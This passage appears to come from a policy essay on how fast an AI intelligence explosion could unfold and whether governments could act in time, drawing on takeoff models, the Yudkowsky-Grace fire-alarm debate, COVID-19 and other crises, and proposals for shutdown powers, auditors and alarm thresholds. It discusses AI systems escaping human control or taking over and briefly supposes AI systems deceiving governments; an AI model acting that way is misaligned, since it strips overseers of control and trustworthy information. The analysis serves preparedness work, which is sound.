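Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *g* is its growth rate, *I* is the amount of research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to *A*, so *g* becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). When *λ* is larger than *β*, progress accelerates, and each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

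If the first doubling took four months, for example, and each later one took 80 per cent as long as the one before, ten doublings would take about 18 months instead of 40. A government that took 37 months to act would then be too late, even though the initial doubling time would have suggested it had enough time.

The DeepMind paper calls the model highly simplistic but also calls it plausible that software research could accelerate in this way. It also reports a survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

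*How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates that a software-driven takeoff, if one happens, has about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, they called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and wrote that they did not put much faith in the specific numbers.

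Developers' own figures suggest that AI is taking over research quickly. Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, according to GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. That is nearly five doublings, or about one a month. The share cannot keep growing at this rate, because fewer than two more doublings would bring it to 100 per cent, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. The paper by Hinton and his co-authors acknowledges that obstacle, along with limited computing hardware and diminishing returns to research, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

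Some forecasts became much more urgent in November 2026, after a new METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had once argued that a slow takeoff was more likely, now thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. It also notes that many people remained sceptical. If Christiano is right, two and a half of those months will have passed by the time the American government's Super Intelligence Force reports in early February. The delays before Britain's lockdown and the Somali relief effort were shorter than six months. The 229 days after Clarke's memorandum fall between 6 and 12 months, and the 37 months before the bailout are well beyond Christiano's range.

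Takeoff speed is the most important unknown in the argument and the one we can learn least about from history. The estimates come from simple models, surveys and personal judgement, and many of the people who make them work for AI companies or for groups that study the danger. Given these estimates, officials should not assume they have years to act, though the evidence is too weak to establish that they have only months.

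### The fire-alarm debate

People might act in time despite a fast takeoff if some early event convinced everyone of the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no such event would come. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

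Yudkowsky based his argument on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it 10 per cent of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. Yudkowsky concluded that people in a group hesitate mainly because they fear looking foolish. He wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but that it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

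He expected signs that AGI was close, but none that would settle the matter. Experts can always dispute what a breakthrough means, because the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be easier than they looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for instance, people learned as much about chess as about progress in AI. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he produced one in 1942.

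Events since 2017 partly support Yudkowsky. He imagined that shortly before AGI, sceptics would object that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now can, but people disagree as much as ever. Christiano warns of a takeover within a year, while President Trump calls such warnings a hoax. However, Yudkowsky's prediction is hard to disprove, because any disagreement counts in its favour. Governments can also act without universal agreement. Congress passed the bank bailout even though 171 House members voted against it.

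Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*, doubting that fire alarms work as he described, even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thought people often leave because an authority or a rule requires it, or because the noise is unbearable. More often, concern spreads gradually, as one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and the group changes its mind. She argued that fear of embarrassment slows this process but does not stop it.

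Grace pointed out that people had taken precautions against several dangers without any single alarm, including damage to the ozone layer and the risk from combining the DNA of different organisms. A few scientists raised the DNA risk in the 1970s, and their concern led to a conference at Asilomar in California, although other scientists opposed them to the end.

Grace's account fits those cases better than Yudkowsky's does, but gradual persuasion could work in a slow takeoff and still fail in a fast one. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and it succeeded because the damage accumulated over decades. Even if Yudkowsky is wrong about how people usually come to accept a danger, he may be right that they should not wait for agreement on the danger from AI.

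### COVID-19 as a rehearsal for a slow takeoff

Many researchers consider a slow takeoff safer because it would give people time to react. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, questioned this in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which she described as fairly speculative. She listed three advantages of a slow takeoff: people could learn from problems with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree early enough that the danger was serious.

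Krakovna argued that governments had all three advantages with COVID-19 and that most wasted them. They had seen SARS, but the new virus could spread from people without symptoms, so the old lessons did not transfer well. Most Western countries made little use of at least a month's notice from China. As late as March 2020, many people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who wanted to act before a consensus formed risked looking panicky. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved first.

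In the comments, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for the virus but more than fast enough for a slow takeoff in which governments would have years to decide. In the inequality's terms, COVID-19 had a fairly short *L* and an even shorter *W*. But Shah also saw a disadvantage with AI, which might never produce a distinct crisis that forced governments to decide quickly.

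Shah's second objection was that AI researchers hope to prevent failures in strong systems by studying failures in weak ones, whereas governments cannot stop new viruses from appearing and have to limit the damage. Krakovna replied that governments can at least make pandemics less likely, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety. Shah also expected AI to bring fewer unfamiliar problems than the pandemic had. When other readers pointed out that governments had failed at familiar tasks too, he accepted that this weakened his point.

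Another reader thought the pandemic had more in common with a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly and spread across the world within months, whereas in a slow takeoff AI would already be doing a lot of visible work. Krakovna partly agreed. She suggested comparing the response in 2020 with a takeoff lasting months, and the lack of preparation in the years before 2020 with a slow takeoff. This seems the best way to use the analogy. For Britain, the first comparison gives a delay of 53 to 80 days. The second gives almost 17 years from the SARS outbreak of 2003, during which the country prepared for influenza instead.

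The response to the pandemic as a whole can also look less discouraging than the response in its first months. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later essay that covers the whole pandemic, predicts that humanity will respond to AI as it usually does to a crisis, neither very well nor very badly. A commenter replied that a typical response is reassuring only if people survive. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* cautiously concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well overall, though it is not clearly safer in every respect.

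### Whether small incidents teach governments anything

If governments learn from minor AI accidents, they may respond to a major one much faster than the historical cases suggest, and the second premise would be too pessimistic. Krakovna saw some evidence of such learning during the pandemic. In a comment added after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, she wrote that governments had generally responded to it faster than to the original virus, which she took as a sign that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers that resemble earlier ones. But she also noted that Britain and Canada had imposed travel bans when Omicron was already spreading at home, so they had acted quickly but in a way they knew would not work.

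Yudkowsky was more pessimistic and proposed a "law of continued failure". A country careless enough to protect all its bank accounts with simple nine-digit passwords, he wrote, will not fix the problem after thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords, because a country capable of fixing it would not have made the mistake. This is too strong as a general law, since Taiwan and South Korea both suffered badly from one outbreak and then prepared well for the next. But he was right that a shock does not immediately make an institution competent, and both governments had years between outbreaks to rebuild their systems.

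Small incidents can also make officials less alert. Before Pearl Harbor, there were three alerts that no attack followed, and a quiet Fourth of July in 2001 helped persuade Clarke that the immediate danger had eased. The AI break-ins of 2026 did little visible damage, so officials could reasonably see them either as a warning or as proof that such accidents are survivable. If companies disclose a break-in every few weeks, the public may start to see them as routine.

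In a slow takeoff, officials could investigate an accident, pass a law and see whether it worked before much more powerful systems arrived. In a fast one, the next accident might involve a system so different that the lessons of the last one no longer applied, much as Britain's plans for an influenza pandemic did not suit COVID-19.

### If the long inaction is already over

The third premise can be turned into a reason for optimism. If the first credible warning about AI came in January 2025, governments had already let 22 months pass by December 2026. Perhaps, then, most of the long inaction is over, and only the shorter interval after a trigger still lies ahead. In the attacks of 2001, the financial crisis, COVID-19 and the Somali famine, that interval was never longer than 31 days. Governments would then act in time if

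time from trigger to action < time from trigger to point of no return

A trigger two months before the point of no return would be early enough by the standards of all four crises.

However, the delays in those cases ended because a disaster or an official finding made the danger undeniable, so their length was not fixed. Without such a trigger, the 22 months could become five years. Governments can also take a long time to act when nobody doubts the danger, as happened in England's second wave.

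The trigger could also come too late. In 2001 the trigger was the attack itself, and the famine declaration came after tens of thousands of people had died. Governments could still act usefully in both cases because most of the people at risk were alive and the state was intact. If AI systems permanently escaped human control, governments might not have a comparable chance to act afterwards.

The government might also never learn of a trigger. An outbreak fills hospitals and a bank failure makes the news, but the first signs of a takeoff would probably appear inside a company, in research results that only its staff could see. The Australian government knew nothing about the Medicare breach for the first 83 days. If AI capabilities doubled every month, they would grow almost sevenfold in that time.

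The fastest responses relied on powers that officials already had. No American official has the power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, so the government might have to ask Congress for it during the emergency.

### Faster government and hasty government

AI could also shorten the delay. Officials could use it to search thousands of reports and connect scattered clues, which nobody managed to do in 2001, or to draft laws and model their effects overnight. Krakovna hoped that the changes brought by a slow takeoff might help create more competent institutions, but thought they might equally cause chaos before better institutions could form.

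Such help would mainly reduce the recognition and implementation lags. But in several of the worst delays, officials already understood the danger and had a plan, but lacked agreement to act. Faster drafting would not have persuaded Congress to fund the bank bailout in April 2008, or Johnson to close pubs in September 2020. A government that suspected AI systems of deceiving people would also have good reason not to rely on their advice.

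Acting quickly can also do harm. President Kennedy's advisers considered an immediate air strike on Cuba, which might have started a war, and the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign injured people even though the virus had disappeared. An order to shut down a widely used AI system could interrupt hospitals, payments or power supplies that depend on it. If only one country gave the order, a less careful rival might also take the lead.

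These risks are a good reason to begin with reversible measures. A company can resume a training run after a two-week pause, at some cost, but nobody can take back a system that has escaped. In the swine flu campaign, officials could have made the vaccine in the spring and decided later whether to give it to people. A government could likewise prepare the legal power, staff and technical means to halt an AI system before deciding whether to use them.

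### Building an alarm in advance

Grace's closing point about fire alarms partly answers Yudkowsky. She noted that people design alarms, deciding beforehand how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when they hear it. She suggested writing cautious rules long before an emergency, when nobody can accuse the people writing them of panicking.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) applies similar thinking to the American government, examining how well it could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign power stealing a powerful model, and someone using AI to develop biological weapons. The paper draws on counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials routinely prepare for events without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

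Wilkinson and colleagues would go further and prepare international agreements for use after a crisis. They argue that the opportunity to act after a crisis is brief and ends once attention moves on or another crisis begins. In the cases they studied, governments mostly used institutions that already existed. After the financial crisis, for example, central banks and the G20 group of large economies gained new authority. They therefore recommend drafting treaties that countries could adopt quickly, giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, developing ways to shut models down, and defining the conditions that would give a government emergency powers.

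This advice makes sense when a crisis leaves governments time to respond, but it does not solve the problem of a fast takeoff. An agreement reached after a disaster helps only if the disaster is survivable and the agreement takes effect before the next system arrives.

Banking regulation already uses conditions set in advance. Since the financial crisis, regulators have scored the world's largest banks on the danger they pose to the financial system. A bank that scores above a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and has to hold more capital, so officials do not have to win the argument for these measures each time.

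A threshold for AI would have to be based on something measurable. According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors propose that developers report the share of their research that AI carries out, the speed of progress, how they divide their research spending, and their use of AI in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors inside the companies, limits on how fast capabilities may grow, and the ability to stop risky experiments. Auditors would matter as much as the reports, because a company in a race has a reason to describe its progress in a way that avoids the threshold.

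The threshold also has to allow for the government's delay. If officials need *t* days to act after an alarm and the danger doubles every *d* days, the alarm has to sound when the danger is no more than 1 ÷ 2^(t/d) of the level at which action would be too late. For a government that takes 31 days, as donors to Somalia did after the famine declaration, the alarm should sound at about 84 per cent of that level if the danger doubles every four months, about half if it doubles every month, and less than 5 per cent if it doubles every week. An alarm set that low would often go off when nothing was wrong. Officials could set it higher if they could act within a day, as the FAA did in 2001, but someone would already need to have the authority to act when the alarm sounded.
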